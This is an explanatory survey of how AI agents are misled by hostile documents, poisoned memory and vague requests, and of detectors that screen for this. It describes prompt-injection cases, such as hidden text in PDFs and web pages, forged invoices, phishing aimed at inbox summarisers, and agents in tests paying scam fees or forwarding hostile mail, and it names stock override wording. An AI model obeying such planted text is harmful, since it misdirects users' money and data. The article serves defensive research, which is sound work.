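# Detecting adversarial input to AI agents: malicious documents, poisoned memory and ambiguous prompts

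## How an agent takes in text, and three ways the text can mislead it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task in steps by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. The tools might be a search engine, a mail client or a payment system. Much of the text an agent reads comes from people other than its user, through web pages, emails, shared files and error messages from other companies' software. Some of that text is hostile, some is wrong, and the user's own request often leaves out something the agent needs to know. Detecting adversarial input means noticing that a text is likely to lead the agent into harm before the agent acts on it. Researchers described the main form of attack in 2023, and by 2026 security companies were finding it on live websites and in phishing mail.

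### The agent loop

An AI office assistant, for example, might read its user's email, keep notes between sessions, send files and pay invoices. Its user asks it to pay this month's invoice from a printing firm. The language model at the centre can only read and produce text, so it cannot open a mailbox or move money itself. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, does everything else. It assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and applies permissions.

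The assistant works in a loop. The harness combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, sometimes saved notes, and the user's request. The model reads this input and produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that requests a mailbox search for the printing firm's name. The harness runs the search and adds the emails it finds to the end of the input. The model reads the whole input again, including the emails, and produces a call to the payment tool with an amount and account number copied from the invoice. The harness checks that the assistant has permission to pay, sends the money and adds the receipt to the input. The loop ends when the model writes a reply to the user instead of another tool call.

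Commercial agents work the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop as the core logic of Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) adds that the loop must also manage how much context the model receives.

At each step, the model reads a single sequence of text, called its context window, which contains both instructions and data, such as the developer's rules, the user's request and the printing firm's email. Labels in the text mark who wrote what, and developers train models to give those labels weight, but nothing outside the model makes it obey them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

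*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) compares this flaw to one in the telephone network, which once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. A new standard fixed this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel, which language models lack. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports the NCSC's reasoning that a model only predicts the next fragment of text, so it has no inherent way to tell a user's data from an operator's instruction. The agency therefore doubts that a similar fix will ever come.

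An agent can't ignore everything in an email that looks like an instruction, because acting on other people's text is most of its job. To pay an invoice, the office assistant has to use the payment details written on it. If the printing firm writes that it needs the artwork in a different format, the user may well want the assistant to provide it. The agent therefore has to judge which text to act on.

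### A document, a memory and a vague request

A malicious document contains text that an attacker wrote for the agent to read. Often the text is an instruction, such as a sentence in an email directing the assistant to send a client list to an outside address. Planting instructions in content that an agent will read while working for someone else is called indirect prompt injection. The document may instead contain only false information. If the user has already asked the assistant to pay an invoice, an attacker can divert the payment with a forged invoice that lists the attacker's account number. A detector that looks for commands will miss the forgery because it contains none.

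Poisoned memory carries the same instruction or falsehood into later sessions. Attackers can plant it in several ways. Suppose the assistant reads a hostile email in March and saves a note that the printing firm has changed banks. In June the user asks for a routine payment, the harness loads the note, and the assistant sends the money to the wrong account. The hostile email is no longer in the context window, so the model reads a short, factual-sounding line in the assistant's own notes. Little about that line looks suspicious unless somebody recorded its provenance (the channel through which the content arrived).

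An ambiguous prompt may involve no attacker. A user might write "send Dana the contract" when the address book lists two Danas, a colleague and a buyer at a rival firm. Or the user might ask the agent to clear the outstanding invoices, forgetting that the firm is disputing one of them. Such requests are underspecified because they leave the action, its target or its permitted scope open. The problem is missing information rather than bad text, so the agent has to notice when it is about to guess.

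In each case the harness runs the same kind of tool call, such as a payment to a valid account by an assistant that has permission to pay. The call alone does not show whether a forger, a stale note or a hurried user caused it. Structural defences, which are fixed rules outside the model, can limit the damage without distinguishing the cases, for example by blocking any payment above a set sum. The causes also compound one another, as when a request to pay whatever is due this week lets in a forged invoice that a request to pay the printing firm its usual monthly fee would have excluded.

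### Where indirect prompt injection came from

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". They argued that once an application fetches outside text and feeds it to a model, an attacker no longer needs access to the application. The attacker can simply leave text where the application is likely to fetch it, on a web page or in an email. They compared processing that text to running a stranger's program.

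To test this, they built a mock assistant much like the one above. It could search, open web pages, read and send email, consult an address book, and write to a simple memory. In one demonstration, an incoming email caused the assistant to read the address book and forward the hostile message to the contacts in it, where other assistants might read it. In another, the assistant read a planted instruction and stored part of it in its notes. After the researchers reset it, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and then the stored text changed its behavior again. The instruction was harmless and made the assistant talk like a pirate, but this was a working example of memory poisoning in early 2023.

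Greshake and colleagues also tested a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, by hiding text in a page open in the user's browser. The chatbot then tried to get the user's real name over several turns of friendly conversation, though the hidden text had specified only the goal, not the tactics. They also found that Bing Chat cut off users who typed known forbidden prompts, but let the same prompts through when they came from a page.

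Greshake and colleagues demonstrated that this route of attack existed, but they did not measure how often the attacks worked. The mock assistant saw only prepared content, and the attack on a code-completion tool was much less effective inside larger programs.

### Attacks in the wild

For a while it was unclear whether anyone outside research was using that route. Google searched an archive of the public web that takes in two to three billion pages a month but leaves out most social media, and published the results in April 2026. Most of what it found was mild: pranks that change a chatbot's tone, attempts to get a business recommended above its rivals, and notices meant to keep AI readers away. A few pages were designed to steal data or wipe the reader's machine, and these looked amateurish. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no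 absolute count, so the growth could be from a very low base.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described more harmful examples in *Fooling AI Agents*, which covers live web pages with planted instructions to make payments, delete databases or leak company contacts. One page advertising a scam product contained 24 separate attempts to make an automated ad checker approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked against an ad checker in use. It graded the attacks by what the attacker wanted because defenders have little information about which ones succeed.

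Zscaler, another security company, ran agents against two hostile sites it had found and reported the results in July 2026 in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The first site posed as documentation for a programming library and presented a three-dollar licence fee as the routine fix for an error. Zscaler tested 26 models on it, using an agent with browsing and payment tools in a sandbox with no spending limit, and four of them paid. The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and carried hidden text that described the site as the authoritative address. One model accepted the fake as genuine when it saw it alongside other web pages, and another did when it saw it alone. No model was fooled when the agent also had the real site in front of it. The text's effect therefore depended on what else the agent had read, so supplying a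 trusted reference may help. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than they had asked for, so those payments are not evidence that any agent fell for the scam.

In October 2026, the email security company Barracuda reported on phishing emails that contain both a lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the AI that summarises the inbox. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email with hidden instructions to falsely list changing the vendor's payment details as a priority task in the summary. Barracuda did not state how widespread the campaign was.

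Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports a related trick, used in more than a million phishing emails since April. The emails contain long stretches of invisible, harmless prose about topics such as puppies and books. This text contains no commands, but it targets the detector itself by making the message look innocent to filters, including those built on language models.

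Misleading text can also come from a legitimate company. In early December 2026 a developer found that error messages from Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool contained requests for AI agents to hand over the user's login name, the agent's operating instructions and other local details. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the company called this a countermeasure against automated abuse and promised to stop; there is no sign that any agent complied. The developer's checks indicated that the messages came from Alibaba's own service over a properly certified connection, so an agent that judged text by its source would have had good reason to trust them.

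None of these reports documents an agent in ordinary use losing its owner's money or files, and most come from companies that sell protection. They are good evidence that people are trying to attack agents, but much weaker evidence of how often they succeed, which requires controlled tests to measure.

### Measuring detection and damage

A detector is a component that judges whether an input, or the agent's reaction to it, is suspicious. Suppose the office assistant's mailbox receives 1,000 emails, 50 of them hostile, and a detector withholds whatever it flags. The user also gives the assistant 200 legitimate tasks. All the counts below are invented.

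| Measure | What it counts | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (recall) | Hostile emails flagged | 45 of 50 = 90% |
| False positive rate | Harmless emails flagged | 19 of 950 = 2% |
| Attack success rate, no detector | Attacks that achieve their goal | 20 of 50 = 40% |
| Attack success rate, with detector | Attacks that achieve their goal | 2 of 50 = 4% |
| Utility, no detector | Legitimate tasks completed | 180 of 200 = 90% |
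| Utility, with detector | Legitimate tasks completed | 176 of 200 = 88% |

The detector missed five hostile emails, but only two did damage because the agent did not act on the other three. Attack success rate therefore measures the agent and its defences together, while the true positive rate measures only the detector. An evaluation also has to measure utility, since an assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero.

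Even with a false positive rate of 2%, most of a detector's alarms can be false when attacks are rare. Of the 64 emails flagged in this example, 45 are hostile. If only ten in 10,000 emails were hostile, the same detector would catch nine of them and also flag about 200 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in twenty would be real. Google had this problem in its web scan, where a simple search for known attack phrases found mostly research papers and security articles about prompt injection. Unit 42's article even opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow its examples, which is itself an instruction to agents embedded in a web page.

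Many of the published figures come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which an agent does realistic tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking software while some of the text it reads contains instructions planted to divert it. The benchmark started with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. Program code checks what the agent did, because a language model acting as judge might also be misled by the planted text.

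The benchmark has since grown to over 900 task-attack pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to test 13 models from six providers. It reports utility both without an attack and under attack, where a task counts only if the agent completes it without harmful side effects.

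In AgentDojo's 2024 tests, the more capable models were often easier to attack, partly because a weak model tends to bungle the attacker's task even after accepting it. A low attack success rate can therefore be a sign of incompetence. A defence that does well in a static test, which uses a fixed set of attacks written without regard to the defence, may also fail against an adaptive attacker, who revises the attack in response to it. Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo so that others could add adaptive attacks, because they thought it very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack.

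Attack success rate doesn't apply to the case of the two Danas, because nobody is attacking. Tests for that kind of failure need underspecified requests instead of planted text. ToolEmu, an earlier benchmark, measures how agents handle such requests.

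## Screening documents before the agent reads them

A detector can check a document before its text enters the context window, which is the earliest chance to stop an attack. Detectors range from lists of suspicious phrases to full language models. Their published accuracy depends heavily on the test set. For example, one classifier from Meta flagged almost no harmless text in one study and almost all the harmless text in another.

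### From the file to the text

An agent usually reads a web page or PDF through an extractor, a program that pulls out the words and discards the fonts, colours and positions. White text on a white background, which a person can't see, is therefore extracted like any other text.

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, describes a small test of this. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions planted in it. The extractor dropped two of them, which sat in a code comment and in an image's description. The other four reached the model as page text, in the same form as the collection days, and three of those four were invisible to a human reader. The visible page gave the price of a subscription as £52, while the model's copy also contained a request to tell the user it was free. (Saxton's agents ignored the request.)

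PDFs allow text to be hidden in more ways. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists several, including text beyond the edge of the page, text underneath an image, transparent text and fonts that draw letters as blanks. Murray found real examples in CVs, where nearly all of the hidden instructions were to hire the candidate or something similar, and in academic papers, where they were to give a good review. Programs also extract different text from the same PDF, and ChatGPT could read some hidden text that a common extraction program skipped. A scanner therefore has to extract text the same way the agent does, or it may approve a different text from the one the agent reads.

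The mismatch between picture and text is a warning sign, and Murray's tool, PhantomLint, looks for it. It first checks whether the wording of each block in a document resembles any of ten typical injection phrases. If a block looks suspicious, PhantomLint renders the smallest area of the page that contains it as an image and runs optical character recognition (OCR) on that image. Words that are in the file but missing from the OCR output count as hidden. The tool raises an alarm only when the suspicious words and the hidden words overlap, so it doesn't flag Murray's own paper, which contains many visible example injections.

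PhantomLint caught the planted text in all 26 documents that Murray built to test the different hiding methods. Across a corpus of 3,402 mostly real documents, Murray reports a false positive rate of about 0.092%, or roughly one harmless document in 1,100, which is very low for this field. But the tool ignores visible instructions by design, and it would probably miss a hidden sentence that resembles none of the ten phrases, such as a false account number.

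A larger test supports checking the file as well as its text. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions. Their best detector combined the extracted text with evidence from the file, such as the position and colour of the letters. On 2,919 PDFs held out of training, it reached an F1 score of 0.960 out of 1. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are real. PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, had low recall when given only the extracted text. Detectors that used only the file's structure were also weak, at least when the harmless PDFs had been through similar editing.

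The same experiment shows that a high score can be misleading. A simple model based on word frequencies got a perfect score, but the researchers' audits showed that it relied on shortcuts in the data. They don't claim that their better detector would work on real-world PDFs or on attack families missing from its training data.

### Keyword rules and small classifiers

The simplest detector is a list of patterns, such as phrases that tell a model to disregard its earlier instructions. Software compares each document with the list and flags any match. Matching is fast and the list is easy to inspect, but the detector only finds wording that somebody anticipated.

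*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested prompt-shield, an open-source tool that the paper's author develops, on 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks that were not used to design it. With only its rules switched on, the tool caught about 92% of attacks that openly tried to override the model's instructions and about 99% of those that asked for data to be sent out. It caught only 35–45% of the subtler planted instructions, which contained no override wording.

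Fine-tuned classifiers are meant to detect attacks in documents before the agent reads them. A developer trains a small language model on thousands of texts labelled as attacks or harmless, and the resulting classifier outputs a score for each label. It can't hold a conversation or call a tool. It takes about 15 milliseconds per text, so a harness can run it on everything. Two common examples are Meta's PromptGuard and the detector from the security company Protect AI.

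Most of these classifiers were trained on attacks typed by users, whereas the attacks in an agent's documents are planted by third parties. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, tested how well such classifiers detect planted instructions. They took 900 passages from each of two question-answering datasets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, and inserted instructions for purposes such as phishing and advertising at the start, middle or end. Protect AI's detector caught fewer than 1% of the instructions that were inserted without any special wording. It caught between 23% and 61% when the instruction followed a phrase telling the model to forget its task, so it seems to respond more to that phrase than to the instruction itself. PromptGuard did much better, catching between 40% and nearly 100% depending on the style and position of the attack,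 and flagged at most 0.22% of the clean passages.

Chen and colleagues then trained their own detectors on SQuAD passages with planted instructions. The best one caught at least 92% of every kind of attack in both SQuAD and TriviaQA. It flagged none of the clean SQuAD passages but 12% of the clean TriviaQA passages, which are messier and often include scraps of website menus. Another detector, built on a different language model, flagged 27% of them. Putting fewer attacks in the training data mostly reduced these false alarms, but increased missed attacks by even more. A detector trained only on passages with instructions at the end did badly when the instructions came at the start. A company that buys a detector should therefore expect more false alarms than the seller measured, unless its documents resemble the ones the seller tested on.

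### Over-defence

Over-defence is a detector's tendency to flag harmless text because it contains words typical of attacks. For example, a detector that has learned to associate "ignore" with attacks can flag a programmer's question about whether it's safe to ignore a compiler warning.

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to measure how often detectors flag harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. They ranked words by how much more common they were in attack data than in ordinary requests, then used a language model and three human reviewers to remove irrelevant ones. They had the language model write harmless sentences around the remaining words. After more checking, they had 339 texts, a third each with one, two and three trigger words. All the texts are harmless, so any flag is a false positive.

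The table shows their results as flag rates. The middle column covers harmless texts from two other benchmarks, and the last covers attacks.

| Detector | NotInject texts flagged | Other harmless texts flagged | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Protect AI (version 2) | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard (commercial) | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
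| GPT-4o, asked to classify | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Li and Liu compare these scores with the 50% that random guessing would get, but this isn't a very useful baseline. A detector that never flagged anything would score perfectly on NotInject, so the scores are only informative alongside recall. Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to detect harmful content in general, comes close to a perfect score but misses most of the attacks.

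PromptGuard hardly ever flagged Chen and colleagues' clean passages. Its result on Li and Liu's harmless texts was different, probably because the texts were of a different kind. Chen and colleagues used factual passages, which rarely ask anyone to do anything, while Li and Liu mostly used things people might type to a chatbot. A detector that flags anything resembling a request would rarely flag the factual passages but would very often wrongly flag the chatbot messages. An office assistant's mailbox contains both kinds of text, and many ordinary emails are requests.

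InjecGuard, in the last row, is Li and Liu's own classifier. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) published it under a new name in *PIGuard*. They trained a first version on about 77,000 texts, then fed it every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so any word it flagged revealed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts using those words, added them to the training data, and retrained the classifier from scratch. Retraining cut the share of NotInject texts it flagged from 36% to 13%, and it caught slightly more attacks. It roughly matched GPT-4o, which took nearly eight seconds per text.

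Over-defence is less common in newer models but still occurs. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran several recent safety classifiers on NotInject. Granite flagged 1.8% of the texts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while Llama Guard 4 went from none to 2.7%. These models screen for harmful content more broadly, so their low rates don't show that they can catch a planted instruction. NotInject consists of short texts on everyday topics, and Li and Liu warn that it may understate over-defence in specialised fields such as medicine and finance.

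### A language model as the scanner

A harness can also use a general-purpose language model to check whether a document contains an attack. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a scanner that checks each tool result this way before the agent reads it. If the model finds an injection, it copies out the planted passage. Ordinary code then searches the tool result for that passage, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, deletes it, and passes the rest to the agent.

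The scanner also reads the hostile text and might obey it, but in Shi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo it mostly didn't. Without a defence, about 55% of attacks succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4.1. With the same model as the scanner, no attack succeeded, and it missed 0.13% of contaminated tool results and flagged 0.56% of clean ones. GPT-4o as the scanner missed 0.23% of contaminated results and flagged 0.07% of clean ones. Spotting an instruction is apparently easier for these models than ignoring one in the middle of other work. On the same benchmark, Protect AI's classifier missed 22% of contaminated results and flagged 28% of clean ones.

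The scanner model has to be capable enough, though. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of contaminated results. Adding a definition of prompt injection to its instructions cut the misses to 16% but raised its false positive rate from almost zero to 11%. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 63% of clean results when it answered directly and missed 76% of contaminated ones when it reasoned first. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family made almost no errors of either kind.

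AgentDojo's standard attacks are also fairly conspicuous, since they use fixed templates such as a fake system message or a heading that marks the text as important. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average attack success rate of 5.9% with PromptArmor over three benchmarks, and a loss of about 4% in utility. The paper presents a competing tool, but the higher rate is still a reason not to assume that PromptArmor generally keeps attack success below 1%.

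### Removing the passage and keeping the document

PromptArmor deletes the suspect passage, whereas a blocking detector stops the agent from using any of the document. Wrongly blocking one document can interrupt a task, and tasks usually involve several. If an agent has to read five documents and the detector has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it will interrupt about 41% of harmless tasks.

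*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding a blocking detector cut a GPT-4o agent's task completion rate on AgentDojo from 69% to 7% when no attack was taking place, though it also reduced the attack success rate to zero.

Das and colleagues' own tool, CommandSans, uses a small model to label every token (a word or a piece of one) according to whether it belongs to an instruction addressed to an AI. The harness then deletes the tokens that do, without trying to decide whether the text is malicious. If an email asks its human recipient to post a form and then orders the recipient's AI assistant to forward bank statements, the harness deletes only the order to the assistant. Because the model only has to recognise instructions, they could train the basic version on 4,000 harmless examples and no attacks. They deliberately chose a model too simple to follow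 instructions itself.

On AgentDojo, this version reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 34.7% to 5.8%, and a second version, also trained on synthetic attacks, reduced it to 3.5%. Utility without an attack didn't fall. The second version did worse than the basic one on BIPIA, a benchmark that plants less formulaic instructions in emails, tables, news and code. The basic version cut attack success there from 57% to 14%, and the second only to 27%. Neither version helped much on questions about code, where CommandSans removed the instruction but left the malicious code that came with it.

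Deleting every instruction to an AI will sometimes delete a useful one. Saxton found an instruction in a software vendor's documentation for AI readers to fetch an index file first, which is probably good advice. *PARSE* (2026) hypothesizes that the tagger may also mislabel the commanding language of contracts and financial reports, but Das and colleagues didn't test on such documents. A more basic limit is that deleting instructions doesn't stop the forged invoice from the office assistant's mailbox, because the invoice contains none.

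DataFilter, a tool from Wang and colleagues, reads the user's task as well as the document. They give the example of an email in AgentDojo that lists things to do this week. Every line is a command, so a filter that removed all commands would empty the email. A filter that also has the user's task can keep the commands relevant to it and delete those that don't belong. Wang and colleagues trained a language model to do this on documents containing simulated injections, paired with cleaned-up copies. Averaged over three benchmarks, the attack success rate fell from over 40% to 2.2%, and utility fell by about 1%. The researchers left out attacks that a computer optimises against the model, and they expect the most sophisticated attackers to get through.

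Chen and colleagues compared two ways of removing planted instructions from a document. In the first, a detector judges each sentence separately and the software rejoins the ones that pass. In the second, a model trained to extract planted instructions writes out the instruction, and the software deletes the longest stretch of the document that matches. Judging sentence by sentence was more reliable, removing between 95% and 99% of the instructions with the better of two detectors. That detector was the weaker one at judging whole documents, so the detector that is best at flagging a document isn't necessarily the best at finding the instruction within it.

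The second method's success ranged from 42% to 100%. It did best on instructions at the end of a passage, where attacks also worked best. Neither method noticeably harmed the answers. A Llama 3 model got 77.8% of its questions right on the original passages and between 77.8% and 78.0% after filtering. The detector may have wrongly flagged some clean passages, but filtering rarely removed the sentence that held the answer.

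### Screenshots

Some agents work only from screenshots of a page rather than its underlying text. Text that doesn't show up in the screenshot can't reach these agents, but an attacker can put instructions into images and pop-ups, or alter pixels to steer the model without words.

*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that examines the screenshot in two ways. The first, which uses no text, measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel and calculates the variance of those changes over the whole image. A normal page has a high variance because it mixes photos, text and buttons. Du and colleagues found that manipulated images tend to be smoother, with a lower variance. Two harmless examples scored around 17,000, and two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672. The detector treats anything below 4,450 as suspicious, a threshold chosen so that about 5% of harmless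 images would fall under it.

SnapGuard's second check examines the text in the screenshot. It inverts the nearly white areas, which makes faint text stand out, and runs OCR on both the original and the inverted copy. It then searches the combined text for prompts to click something, requests for passwords, invitations to follow links, and attempts to override the agent's instructions.

Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on WAInjectBench, which has 948 harmless images and 2,185 malicious ones covering eight attacks. SnapGuard had a true positive rate of 66% and a false positive rate of 9%, for an F1 score of 0.75. The true positive rate varied by attack, from 82% down to 13% for one that alters product images within a screenshot. When the harmless images were full screenshots rather than images with text in them, SnapGuard flagged 14%.

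Detectors built for text did far worse when given text recovered by OCR. PromptGuard caught 7% of the attacks, and PromptArmor caught 29%. Many of these attacks contain no explicit instruction for OCR to recover. GPT-4o, given the images directly, caught 55% with no false alarms, but took 14.5 seconds per image compared with SnapGuard's 1.8. Du and colleagues rank SnapGuard higher because of its F1 score. But 70% of the benchmark images are malicious. On a website where almost none are, GPT-4o's lack of false alarms could easily be worth more than SnapGuard's extra 11 points of recall.

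### When almost every document is harmless

Suppose a company's agents read 1,000,000 documents, of which 100 are hostile. A detector with 90% recall catches 90 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless documents. Under 1% of the 10,089 alarms are then real. Perfect recall would add only ten real alarms, and the share would still be under 1%.

If the false positive rate is cut to 0.01%, the detector raises about 100 false alarms alongside the same 90 real ones, so about 47% of alarms are real. In general, if *p* is the share of documents that are hostile, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, *f* has to be about as small for the alarms to be useful.

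Here is what some of the published error rates would mean for the same million documents, assuming that they carried over unchanged:

| Detector and test | Hostile documents caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in PromptArmor, AgentDojo | 99.8 | 700 | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 in PromptArmor, AgentDojo | 99.9 | 5,599 | 1.8% |
| SnapGuard, WAInjectBench | 66 | 89,991 | 0.07% |
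| InjecGuard, attacks and ordinary harmless texts | 77 | 142,586 | 0.05% |
| Protect AI's classifier, AgentDojo | 78 | 284,072 | 0.03% |

False positive rates measured on benchmarks probably wouldn't carry over unchanged to a real mailbox. Benchmark designers often pick harmless texts that are hard to classify, so a real mailbox might produce fewer false alarms, although Chen and colleagues' results on unfamiliar documents suggest it might produce more. Most test sets are also too small to settle the question. If a detector flags none of 900 clean documents, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes around 30,000 clean documents with no false alarms.

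The harm from a false alarm depends on how the harness responds. Nobody would read through 9,999 false warnings to find 90 real ones, and blocking 9,999 good documents would annoy many people, but users might not notice if the harness deleted one unneeded sentence from each. The best argument for removal is that it tolerates error rates that would make a blocking detector unusable.

Another way to lower the rate is to require two different warning signs, as PhantomLint does with suspicious wording and hidden text. If two detectors each have 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and their errors are independent, they will both flag only 0.01% of harmless documents. They would both flag 81 of the 100 hostile ones, and about 45% of the alarms would be real. In practice, two text classifiers will often make errors on the same words, so the second sign should come from something other than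 the wording, such as the file's layout.

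## Watching how the model and the run react to a document

A detector can also check how a document affects the model that reads it. A planted instruction written in polite, ordinary prose may contain no suspicious phrase, but if it works, it changes the model's internal state and eventually the agent's tool calls. Detectors that measure these changes usually need extra computation, and most do poorly on documents that mislead the agent with a false fact instead of an instruction.

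### Reading the model's hidden states

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state or activation, which it updates layer by layer. The hidden state of the last token draws on all the text before it, because the model uses it to choose the next token. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input. It's usually linear, meaning it multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score.

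*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) screens documents with a probe. The harness runs the document, without the user's request, through an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The probe takes the last token's hidden state from one layer, which the researchers chose for its accuracy on held-out training examples. It flags the document if the estimated probability of an injection is above 50%. The researchers trained the probe on 20,000 texts, half of which had instructions inserted. The model doesn't generate any text, so a check takes only about 0.03 seconds.

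PIShield flagged 0.5% of clean texts on average and missed 1.4% of attacks. PIGuard missed 70% of the same attacks, and PromptArmor, whose accuracy depends heavily on the model behind it, missed 46%. When Zou and colleagues tried a version of Llama that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, the probe failed at every layer. This supports their explanation that instruction-trained models represent a text differently when it contains an instruction. PIShield may therefore flag legitimate instructions too, as they acknowledge. Their clean texts came largely from question-answering datasets, so the false positive rate could be much higher in a mailbox full of requests.

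A probe can also read the agent's hidden state just before the agent acts, reusing computation the agent needs anyway. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs such probes on tool outputs in many of its products. A probe typically serves as a first filter and sends suspicious outputs to a slower check, so each false alarm triggers another model call.

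Earlier probes had near-perfect scores on a measure called AUROC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless case. Kale and Vishwanath showed that such scores can mean little by getting an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on AgentDojo runs from six open models without looking at the model. They used only seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the length of the text. In the usual test, the harmless cases come from other points in the same attacked runs, so a classifier can do well by learning when injections tend to arrive. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) had given a similar warning in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, after a case study of a model that operates websites from screenshots.

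Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with harder harmless cases. A "clean twin" is the same point in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They also tested ordinary instructions meant for people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They then retrained the probe with twins and look-alikes as harmless examples, and with some attacks stripped of their formatting. The table shows the median share of each kind of text that the probes flagged at the default threshold. "Familiar" applications appeared in the training data.

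| Text | Standard probe, familiar | Retrained probe, familiar | Standard probe, new | Retrained probe, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Instructions to people | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacks in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The retrained probe is much better, but in familiar applications it still flags a third of the instructions addressed to people. In new applications it misses 42% of the plain-text attacks, partly because its scores are lower there. Kale and Vishwanath also tried a threshold that flags 1% of normal outputs from the training applications. At that threshold, the probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in familiar applications and 82% in new ones.

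A company that rents a closed model can't read its hidden states, but it can run documents through a separate open model, as PIShield does. Researchers have also tried other uses for probes. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes a harness that inserts a prewritten opening into the agent's reasoning when a probe raises an alarm. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tests probes on documents that tell the agent to save something to memory.

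### A planted test task

A simpler way to test whether a document can divert a model is to give the model an easy task along with the document and check whether it still does the task. In known-answer detection, the harness generates a random secret key, tells a separate model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows, and then appends the document. If the key is missing from the output, the document has probably diverted the model, so the harness flags the document before the agent acts on it.

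With an ordinary model, this test wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean texts, depending on the type of text, and missed up to 21% of one kind of optimised attack. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) improved the test by training the detection model to be easier to hijack. In each of three rounds, a search program looked for a string of characters to place before planted instructions. The string had to make a second model, standing in for the application, carry out the instructions while the detection model still repeated the key. Each round then trained the detection model to leave out the key when given those texts but repeat it when given clean ones. This is a minimax problem, in which the search maximises the attacker's success and the training minimises it.

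The resulting detector, DataSentinel, flagged at most 1% of clean texts in each of seven types of task and missed at most 7% of the instances of any existing attack. It needs one extra model call per document, which took about 1.6 seconds. The application's own model took 15.3 seconds to do its task, so the extra call added roughly 10% to the running time.

These tests used mostly short texts, and DataSentinel did far worse on long ones. Zou and colleagues ran it on clean inputs from two long-document datasets, and it flagged every input. A model trained to be easily diverted may fail to repeat the key after any long text, even if the text contains no attack.

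The method also depends on the planted instruction competing with the test task. DataSentinel missed 87% of attacks when the attacker had adapted the text to the detector and the attacker's task was the same type as the application's (judging whether a text is positive or negative). A forged invoice may contain no competing task, so the model could read it, repeat the key correctly and pass it as clean.

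### Running the step a second time

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests the agent's proposed action instead of the document, on the premise that an agent controlled by a document will probably propose the same action even without the user's request.

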